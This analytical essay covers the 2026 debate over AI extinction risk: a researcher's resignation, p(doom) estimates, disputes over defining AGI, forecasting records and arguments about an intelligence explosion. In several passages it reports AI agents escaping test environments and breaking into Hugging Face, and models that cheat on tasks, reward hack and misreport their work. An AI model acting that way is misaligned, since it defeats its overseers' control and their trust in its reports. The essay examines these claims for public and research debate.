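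Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He had spent three years working on the early training of models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives and senior researchers had privately told him of fears they toned down for the press.

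The post was less sweeping than its most famous line. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, but not fake. He said these people could see the hazards and carried on because they expected a less careful competitor to overtake them if they stopped. He thought private companies should not make that decision alone.

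Departing employees had said such things before, but Evan Hubinger's public agreement was surprising because he still works at Anthropic, where he leads research on alignment, the problem of making AI act as its developers intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another team at the company, added in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

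Many readers were new to p(doom), AI researchers' term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed Hubinger's figure with Hinton's 10% to 20% and a 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. These figures estimate different things. Hubinger and Hinton were talking about extinction, in Hubinger's case within ten years, while Amodei was talking about things going "really, really badly". All three are personal judgments, since there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate.

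Some of the reporting blurred such differences. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) attributed a warning of destruction "this decade" to all three researchers, although only Coxon had written that. A few paragraphs after quoting Marks's view that this could happen "in the next few years", the article said that nobody was warning of an imminent threat.

### Seventy million views by the next evening

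PBS News Hour opened its next broadcast with the resignation and reported that Coxon's post had drawn more than 70 million views. Fortune (2026) put the count above 150 million on 10 September. Views are a poor measure of readers because X can count the same person more than once and also counts people who scroll past. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, which is probably an overestimate. Even a fraction of that number would far exceed the audience *Nature*'s editors could have expected.

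Television and politicians took up the story immediately. In *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), Coxon told CBS News that AI's development did not look very different from *The Terminator*. Researchers had spent years trying to avoid that kind of comparison. On the BBC's *Newsnight*, Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence.

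This account of the *Newsnight* exchange comes from Ball's essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect* that October. Ball found the reaction strange because the junior researcher had repeated claims that were at least twelve years old, and far more eminent people had made them in 2023. Ball suggests that the posts may have been the final straw for people already uneasy about AI, and complains that journalists hardly questioned where the claims came from.

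Axios offers another explanation. A researcher may use "10%" as shorthand for deep uncertainty, but most people hear a safety warning. If Boeing's head of safety said before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing did not know how to fix it, passengers would take this as a warning. The analogy helps to explain why Hubinger's reply caused more alarm than the resignation, but not why similar numbers had caused less alarm before. The summer's break-ins were probably a large part of the reason, since people no longer had to imagine an AI system escaping its makers' control. But the break-ins, Hubinger's reply and the public's existing unease coincided, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

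### The charge returns

Critics began to answer the next day. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport wrote of joining a "chorus of voices" already pushing back. Newport, a computer scientist, doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent, but did not tell others to stop discussing the possibility. Newport argued that the systems that had broken into companies that summer belonged to a narrow class: agents with hacking tools and few safety checks, left to run for days without supervision. In Newport's view, companies could stop building them and lose almost no revenue. Even someone who rejects superintelligence altogether could accept this argument for acting on the same evidence that had frightened believers.

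The distraction hypothesis returned within three days. On 11 September, Albergotti (2026) warned in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that blindly believing those who say AI could kill us means missing real risks, such as economic or social upheaval. By 14 September the hypothesis was in the headline of Lennard (2026), *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, which called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Altman, Amodei and Musk had by then joined the calls for a slowdown, and Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

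Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* followed on 16 September 2026. Its writer, Richard Seymour, borrowed the word "criti-hype" from the scholar Lee Vinsel, who coined it for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". On this view, a warning that a product could end the world also advertises the product's power. Seymour accepted that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said, which critics in 2023 had seldom accepted about the people signing letters. Lennard likewise thought the executives' real beliefs hardly mattered. Both were arguing about the effects of the warnings, which can distract people whether or not they are sincere.

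The left was divided. On the day Lennard's article appeared, Futrelle argued in *The Nation* that the summer's incidents had left "AI risk deniers" no excuse, and called for aggressive regulation. An earlier piece in the same magazine had dismissed talk of existential threats as a marketing strategy. Different people wrote the two pieces, so the contrast does not prove that anyone changed their mind, but it does suggest that the danger had become much harder to dismiss.

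A different group of critics wanted less regulation of AI. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes social media accounts that accused people warning about AI of running a paid influence campaign, either for left-wing causes or to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston says that industry insiders and political groups opposed to regulation were spreading the accusation, but concedes that well-funded groups also promote the warnings. Critics who wanted to restrain the industry and critics who wanted to leave it alone therefore made overlapping charges about whom the warnings served, though only those who wanted restraint did so to draw attention to present harms.

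### The two waves compared

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who warned | Professors and company heads, in letters organised by nonprofits | Company employees, one of them resigning, as well as chief executives |
| What prompted it | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Break-ins by AI agents, then the resignation |
| What they wanted | A six-month pause; priority for the risk of extinction | A slowdown, and different conditions inside the companies |
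| Who called it a distraction | Mostly AI ethics researchers, then *Nature* | Mostly journalists and essayists |
| Harms the critics stressed | Bias, misinformation, exploited workers | Data centres, weapons, economic upheaval, the power of a few billionaires |

Critics replied to each warning about as quickly. Gebru and her co-authors answered the pause letter within days, and so did critics of the extinction statement. The evidence behind the warnings changed most. In 2023 the signatories had to extrapolate from a chatbot that could pass exams, whereas Marks could point to systems that had "hacked their way out" of test environments without anyone asking them to. This made the warnings harder to dismiss as science fiction, though it did not show that AI could kill everyone.

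The harms in the last row overlap more than the table shows. Gebru and her co-authors had named concentrated power in 2023, *Nature* had raised AI weapons, and *Undark* had mentioned the environment. But the emphasis did change. Lennard wrote of "AI war machines" and of Palantir, a company that sells surveillance software, and bias, the leading example since Crawford's 2016 essay, had faded. The change is partly due to events, since data centres had become a grievance in many American towns by 2026. The writers' backgrounds probably also played a part. Bender and Gebru had spent years studying what language models learn from biased text, while Lennard and Seymour write about politics.

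Ball quotes Bender lamenting "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", a complaint close to one Kak had made to *Nature* three years earlier. It applies differently to the second wave because Coxon was not an executive. Interviewers still treated his three years inside the companies as a qualification to predict the fate of humanity. That experience did qualify him to report what his colleagues believed, which was most of what he had claimed.

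Lennard's point about timing does not show whether the warnings distract people. Axios notes that Americans had begun to turn against AI over data centres, jobs and power bills well before extinction became a mainstream topic. Much of that discontent therefore grew while few people were hearing the warnings. A decline in discontent after September 2026 would support the distraction hypothesis and continued growth would count against it, though other events could cause either.

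## Is AGI too vague an idea to discuss usefully?

OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that when Brockman was asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had built AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, a scholarly body, noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had given a definition or a test.

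Critics have complained for years that the idea of AGI is too vague. They argue that nobody can test a claim about AGI until people agree on what would count as AGI. Until then, a company can announce that AGI is here, a sceptic can deny it, and no experiment can show that either is wrong. Both can also change their definitions when the evidence goes against them. Warnings about AGI are as untestable as promises about it, so on this view discussing its dangers is a waste of time.

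### The case against the word

OpenAI's record is the best evidence that people change what they mean by AGI. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". According to later press reports, it agreed with Microsoft in 2023 that it would have AGI once its systems could generate $100 billion in profit. In 2024 it showed its staff a five-level scale that ran from chatbots to AI able to do the work of an entire organisation, and Fortune (2024) noted that the scale didn't mention AGI. By September 2026 three of its executives were describing its progress differently, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. One said AGI would come before the end of the year, one put progress at 80%, and Brockman described AGI as a spiritual concept.

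Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call the term "a vague signifier" and argue that people define it in whatever way suits their finances. They say this vagueness already does harm. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has said that we need not worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Nobody can check a promise about an undefined machine, but people can still use it to justify delaying emissions cuts. Hanna and Bender think such promises also helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives had just passed.

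Their example of the Microsoft contract fits the argument less well. As they admit, $100 billion in profit is a fairly precise threshold, but it measures the wrong thing, since a company could earn that much from a popular chatbot that nobody would mistake for a general intelligence. They also advise readers to ask which social problems a person who talks about AGI wants to hide. That is a sensible question about motives, but the answer would not show whether the danger is real.

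In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and fourteen colleagues (2025) object more narrowly to making AGI the main goal of AI research. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, had helped write the reply to the 2023 pause letter. The paper describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse.

One problem with the vagueness of "AGI" is an illusion of consensus. Researchers who use the same word assume they want the same thing, so they never argue about what they ought to want. Another problem is bad science, because a team that has not said exactly what it is testing can present almost any result as progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention researchers who built a model that could link objects to their visual context and offered this as evidence of "imagination".

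Critics of the term complain that people present value judgements about intelligence as technical findings. A definition based on economically valuable work, for instance, counts writing advertisements but not looking after an elderly parent unpaid.

Another trap is that a field can end up with its goals through luck and money. For decades most researchers neglected neural networks for reasons that turned out to be mistaken, while companies bet heavily on expert systems. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues fear that AGI is a similar mistake. But AGI was itself an unfashionable goal twenty years ago, and someone could have used much the same argument then to steer researchers away from it.

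What they call "generality debt" builds up when developers promise that a system will do anything and so put off deciding what it is for. Engineers can test a bridge because somebody has specified the loads and winds it must withstand, but nobody can write such a specification for a machine that is supposed to work everywhere. Finally, too few people choose the goal. The largest models cost more to train than even rich universities can afford, so a handful of companies make the choice, and psychologists who study intelligence have little say.

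Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to let more people choose them. They doubt that a better definition of AGI would be enough, though they concede that they cannot rule out one that avoids the traps. They think "intelligence" and "generality" sound so promising that people would keep reading utopias and dystopias into AGI however carefully someone defined it.

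Most of this is persuasive as advice about research, but very little of it counts against discussing AGI's dangers. People who want to ban superintelligence would agree that it is a bad goal. The point about utopias and dystopias does count against discussing the dangers, because it applies to warnings as much as to advertisements.

### Four definitions applied to the same models

The vagueness matters because the rival definitions led to different verdicts on real systems in late 2026. The two top models on an AI capabilities index kept by the research organisation Epoch AI were then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model that Brockman had introduced.

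By the definition in OpenAI's charter, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are not AGI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models and four others on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch is one employer, and its work may be unusually hard for AI. OpenAI has a broader test of professional tasks, GDPval, but EconoTimes (2026) points out that it published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. Huxiu gives less formal evidence, describing a San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

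Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed the graded scale in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They approve of the charter's focus on what a system can do, but object that some abilities have no clear price and that laws or customs may prevent a capable system from being used for a job. They instead rate systems on the breadth and depth of their abilities. An "Emerging" AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A "Competent" AGI matches the median skilled adult on most of these tasks, an "Expert" AGI matches the top tenth, and the scale continues up to systems that outperform everyone. The comparison is with people who have the skill in question, so a model's French is compared with that of French speakers. In a 2025 revision,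 Morris and colleagues wrote that no public system had yet reached "Competent", the level they think best matches what most people have meant by AGI.

GPT-6 Astra is a borderline case on this scale. It did extremely well on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out the goal of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. This looks very much like learning new skills. But it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it could carry forward only the notes it saved, and 99.9% in one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. Anyone grading it must first decide which set-up counts as "the model". It is also unreliable. Huxiu reports that it can handle 12-hour jobs alone if the required success rate is 50%, but only 70-minute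 jobs if the required rate is 80%.

Morris and colleagues say that settling such cases would require a standard set of tasks, which does not exist. In May 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind were still proposing a list of the mental abilities the tasks should cover (*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*).

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It breaks this down into ten broad abilities, taken from the psychological theory behind most modern intelligence tests. Each ability is worth 10%, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

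One advantage of this approach is that psychologists settled on the abilities before the dispute about AGI, so a company cannot quietly drop the ones its model lacks, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes. Adding up the scores is more questionable. A model with perfect marks in nine abilities and no lasting memory would score 90%, which sounds close to human, although a person with no lasting memory would need constant care. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) suggests averages that penalise gaps more heavily. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-5's single zero would reduce its overall score to zero.

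In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would certainly do better, but probably not well enough to qualify as AGI. While solving ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra invented its own notation to track the rules, then lost it when the task ended.

The fourth definition leads to the opposite conclusion. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment invited by *Nature*, that AGI had already arrived. They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary and recommend judging machines as we judge each other, by conversation and problem-solving. They do not require a body, since paralysis did not make Stephen Hawking less intelligent. They do not require autonomy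 either, and compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. If the models of early 2026 met this definition, their stronger successors do too.

Philosophers quickly objected to this. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Tim Maudlin revived an old objection to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. A big enough look-up table could in principle produce all the right answers, but nobody would call it intelligent. This is a serious problem for a theory of the mind, but it should not reassure anyone about safety, because a system that produces working plans for an attack is dangerous whether or not it understands them. Daniel Story's criticism is harder to set aside. He pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, yet call it a human-centred bias to count the cognitive tasks for which humans use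 their bodies.

| Definition | What a system must do | Verdict on the strongest models of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Work autonomously and beat people at most economically valuable work | Not AGI |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" level | Match the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, including learning | Borderline, with no standard test |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult on ten abilities | Not scored, probably not AGI |
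| Chen and colleagues | Do almost all human cognitive tasks, judged by behaviour; autonomy not needed | AGI since early 2026 at the latest |

Most people who have studied these models would accept that they are excellent at mathematics, poor at remembering, and unreliable on long tasks, but they disagree about which of these facts should decide whether to call the models AGI. Autonomy is the clearest example, since OpenAI's charter requires it for AGI and Chen and colleagues say it is unnecessary. Autonomy also matters a great deal to anyone worried about losing control of AI, so they can infer little about that danger from the news that AGI has arrived in Chen's sense.

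### Blurred edges and rival meanings

Defenders of the term reply that many useful words are imprecise. Countries set different temperature thresholds for a heatwave, but hospitals still prepare for heatwaves. Chen and colleagues similarly say that we recognise clear cases without exact boundaries. For example, a person has general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. Even Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept part of this, noting that scholars have never agreed on what privacy or fairness means and that the argument has been healthy. But they object to people using "AGI" as if its meaning were settled.

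Besides having blurred edges, AGI has definitions that measure different things, such as economic output, memory and breadth of skill, whereas every definition of a heatwave involves temperature. Two people who disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI may be like two people who disagree about whether a town is big because one is thinking of its population and the other of its area. They can settle the matter quickly by saying what they mean. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, advises checking the definition whenever someone mentions AGI.

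It helps if people set their criteria for AGI before they see the results. The consultancy Forrester published its criteria in August 2025, and a year later, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, it declared that GPT-6 Astra met them, a claim we can at least check. Unfortunately, Forrester's lowest grade of AGI only has to be effective "within a specific domain under close supervision", so a system can qualify without being very general.

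Forrester accuses sceptics of moving the target as well, and singles out the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had helped to write the ten-ability definition. When Huang announced that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and then pointed to a list of ten hard tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The bet was older than GPT-6 Astra, so Marcus had not invented the tasks to exclude it. Still, a sceptic with two definitions can use whichever one the latest model fails. Marcus (2026) called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, but expected it to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world.

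### Dangers that do not depend on generality

A better reply is to describe the danger without using the word. *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, gives the example of a malicious expert who wants to create a biological weapon. A model with powerful biological capabilities would be enough, even if it could not write novels or run a business. The same goes for large-scale cyberattacks. AI has also improved unevenly, overtaking people in some fields while lagging far behind in others. If this continues, the first dangers to society as a whole will probably come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in the rest, and people who wait for AGI before they worry would be too late.

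GPT-6 Astra's results fit this picture. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office work. The perfect score does not mean that criminals can use the model to attack a hospital, because OpenAI tries to block such uses and real networks have defenders. But the office score is no reassurance, because a model can be poor at office work and still be very good at hacking.

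Transformer makes the same argument about harms that have already happened. AI's language ability has upended the market for translators, even without general intelligence. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, flattered users so persistently that it may have contributed to several suicides. People who care mostly about present harms and people who fear catastrophe could therefore both examine particular abilities and their effects without needing to mention AGI.

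Some risks, such as loss of control, may not depend on AGI, although Transformer concedes that they do. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, but that machine might be bad at running a shop. Todd also thinks that AI could automate AI research before it can do most other jobs. The agents that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 needed only to be good at hacking and able to work unsupervised.

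Todd nevertheless gives a reason to keep some idea of generality. An AI with narrower abilities than a person's remains a tool that makes people more productive. An AI that could do nearly everything a person can might act independently, more like a new workforce or even a new species, which could lead to explosive economic growth or to people losing control of their future. Separate tests of hacking, persuasion and planning could miss this danger, because it would come from one system having all these skills at once. This is the best argument for continuing to discuss AGI, though people would still need to say which skills they mean.

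### Arrival dates and named capabilities

The objection that AGI is too vague applies most strongly to arguments about when it will arrive. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, recalls that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced its arrival in 2023, because language models could already do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Chen and colleagues considered it to be here by February 2026, Forrester dated its arrival to that September, and it has yet to arrive by the standard in OpenAI's charter. People who give dates years apart may expect the same machines. Forecasts are more useful when forecasters describe what they are predicting, as the believers among *Common Ground*'s contributors did before giving their dates.

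Some of the people building AI have given up on the word too. Shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its head, Sam Altman, called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Brockman called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the same briefing where he welcomed everyone to the AGI era. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has not rejected the term so bluntly, but he often speaks of "a country of geniuses in a datacentre" instead. All three are still trying to build more capable systems, so the underlying question would remain even if people abandoned the word.

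The objection that AGI is too vague applies much less to claims about specific capabilities. The AI Futures Project, for example, forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", which could replace the entire software engineering staff of a leading AI project. Todd put the chance that AI will automate AI research before 2029 at about 25%, and would count it as automated if a company's progress would slow more from no longer using the AI than from firing all its human researchers. Companies are unlikely to run this test, and the 25% is a personal judgement. But people who disagree with Todd know what they are disagreeing about, and by 2029 the companies' staff should have a fair idea of who was right.

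## Is it reasonable to discuss a danger that no one can yet demonstrate?

A warning can specify exactly which capability it concerns and still be a guess. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no examples of one causing harm, whereas a lawyer can find people whom biased software has misjudged. Critics conclude that fear of superintelligence is speculation and that serious people should spend their time on harms they can document.

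### The charge of speculation

In November 2026, two months after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, six researchers argued that any rational p(doom) is "vanishingly slim". In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that a significant p(doom) depends on companies building AGI soon. They argue that nobody can give a precise roadmap to AGI because nobody knows how to build it: "If they did, they would have done so already." They infer that the companies must be counting on AI systems to work out how, and they see no evidence that this is even remotely likely. AI can write and debug code, but they consider that hardly sufficient, and they ask why our machines should manage what we cannot.

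A year earlier, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) had reached a similar verdict by checking the warnings of 2025 against the record. Its two main targets were Yudkowsky and Soares's book and *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over its own development. Both depend on I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, of which El Louadi found "exactly zero instances" in sixty years. Systems meant to improve themselves gained a little for a round or two and then stalled. Humans had devised every major advance in design, and models had improved as companies spent more on them, with no sudden acceleration. El Louadi therefore separates observable risks, such as lost jobs and concentrated power, from speculative ones, and wants governments to deal with the observable risks.

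Believers often reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. El Louadi answers that sixty years without evidence ought to make us more sceptical. That depends on whether we should have expected evidence by now. Good's intelligence explosion starts only when a machine is about as capable as people at designing machines, and for most of those sixty years computers could barely make sense of a paragraph. Their failure to redesign themselves is very weak evidence about systems that can do research.

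One of El Louadi's statistics has a similar problem. Between 2021 and 2025, the yearly improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6, while spending on research rose steeply. El Louadi reads this as diminishing returns. But scores cannot exceed 100%, and the best models were approaching that limit. El Louadi concedes that data up to 2025 cannot rule out a later acceleration.

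The argument about roadmaps is weaker than it looks, because the lack of a roadmap is only weak evidence about whether something will happen. At the start of 2026, no mathematician had published a workable route to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. That November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). P versus NP, another famous problem, also had no roadmap, and it is still open.

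A result from 2026 also shows that AI can now make discoveries that had defeated the people who built it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that in October an internal Claude model found, with no human input, the core of a method that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computer scientists had relied on that hypothesis to show that many other problems were hard. Mathematics is unusually favourable ground, though, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. Nobody can check a design for a superintelligence that way, so someone would have to build it and see what it did.

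### What the forecasting record is worth

Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, criticizes the people making forecasts more than the forecasts themselves. Ball argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes someone a less reliable commentator. Ball thinks Coxon and Evan Hubinger were sincere, but says Hubinger's 10% figure seems "plucked out of thin air" and complains that no interviewer asked where it came from.

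The failed forecasts of Herbert Simon and I. J. Good give Ball plenty of support. Ball's own leading example is less useful because its deadline hasn't passed. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. Ball says this leaves drug developers aghast, and they may well be right to doubt it.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) provides better evidence. Forecasters often measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the hours a person would need. Using an 80% success rate, Naam compared such forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. The task lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times too long for both companies. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores were closer, but still 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times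 too long for Google. At OpenAI, the gap between forecast and reality widened from June to October 2026.

Not all forecasters have taken this as a reason to wait. The AI Futures Project published an update that same November titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists in its references. Researchers at METR, the organisation whose benchmark Naam criticises, admit in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

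A record this poor is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a year, but a much weaker reason to believe that the danger is tiny. Sceptics such as Hubert Dreyfus have made bad forecasts too. Hattiangadi and colleagues offer no calculation for "vanishingly slim", just as Hubinger offered none for 10%. If nobody can forecast AI well, it makes sense to consider a wide range of probabilities, and excluding everything above one in a million from that range takes a lot of confidence.

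### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Hattiangadi and colleagues direct much of their criticism at *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper that Chan, Winter and colleagues published in September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Eric Horvitz, who in 2009 co-chaired the panel that doubted an intelligence explosion would happen. Chan, Winter and colleagues argue, without claiming to know that an explosion is coming, that the preliminary evidence makes one possible and that the stakes make it urgent to find out.

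The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems in effect become extra researchers. Anthropic has reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level without costing more to run, a single leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. But today's systems still disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport what they have done, and GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

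Adding researchers does not guarantee faster progress, because they use up the easy ideas first. Chan and colleagues describe the balance between more researchers and harder ideas with a number called *r*, the returns to research effort. If AI does all the research, progress fades when *r* is below 1, because ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. Progress continues at the same pace when *r* is exactly 1 and accelerates when it is above 1.

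An earlier study of three subfields of AI gave central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Using averages from that study, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling in the quality of AI software would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the second would take about 3.4 and the third 2.6. Within about a year and a half, progress would be ten times faster than now.

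These figures are very uncertain, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. For two of the three subfields, the 90% interval extends below 1, in one case to 0.38, a value at which the process would die out. The data also come from years when companies were rapidly adding computing power, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from the extra computing power. If so, the true *r* is lower.

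Hattiangadi and colleagues object that progress could stall for lack of hardware, data or a conceptual breakthrough. Chan and colleagues discuss most of these obstacles and take some seriously. They accept, for example, that an explosion driven by software alone looks impossible if experiments must grow in step with the largest models, and that nobody knows whether they must. The objection about a missing breakthrough is harder to answer, because no model of research can include an idea that nobody has had. For the same reason, nobody can say that such an idea is needed.

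Economists and philosophers have tried to work out how much the known obstacles matter. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, found that in their model bottlenecks did not prevent explosive growth so long as automation advanced fast enough. Tom Davidson also helped to write the September paper, so this is not independent support. Ord (2026) is more cautious, showing in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can run away towards infinity only if the time between one generation of AI and the next shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and nobody knows how far companies can shorten that. But Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never runs away, which could still be too fast for a parliament to keep up with.

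Hattiangadi and colleagues also wrongly say that Chan and colleagues predict full automation of AI research by 2028. Chan and colleagues say that tentative extrapolations suggest AI will automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028, and that full automation within a few years "should be taken seriously". These extrapolations are open to Naam's criticism because they rely on METR's measure of task length.

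Google DeepMind has given two accounts of whether AI is already speeding up its own development. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the lab's models, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and said that people remained involved even where AI had taken over parts of the work. A human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

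The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, explains the term as covering any technique that lets AI contribute to later versions of itself. Asking Gemini to find a bug in the next Gemini would qualify. The safety report assessed whether the whole process, from idea to finished model, had become much faster. AI could help at every stage without speeding up the whole process that much if the slowest stages still depended on people or long training runs. Still, both accounts come from the same company within about two months, and outsiders cannot check either.

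El Louadi's summary of the record was therefore fairer in November 2025 than it would be now. AI has since made discoveries without human guidance and does a growing share of AI research. No one has yet observed the runaway process that Good described, and it had apparently not begun at one leading laboratory as of October.

### The July break-in

Chan and colleagues treat the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an illustration of how people could lose control of AI. They fear that more capable systems might keep running outside their makers' computers, in networks that are hard to contain.

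Hattiangadi and colleagues blame OpenAI alone. It had trained the models to be persistent, removed many of their safeguards and left them running for weeks with too little supervision. They say that words like "rogue" imply intentions that language models do not have. In their view, the models were reward hacking, which means completing a task in a way the designers did not intend. Even a Roomba robot vacuum has been known to do that. Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who makes a similar point: "OpenAI did not have proper security measures in place." She adds that people could have switched the system off at any time if they had been paying attention.

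The criticism of OpenAI seems right, but it doesn't rule out the other reading. If a zookeeper leaves a gate open and the tiger walks out, the zookeeper is to blame, but the zoo has also learned that the tiger will leave when it can. Carelessness explains how the agents were able to get out, but not why they used the opportunity to attack a company that had nothing to do with their task. Saying that the agents had no intentions doesn't help much, since the damage to Hugging Face was the same whether they had any or not.

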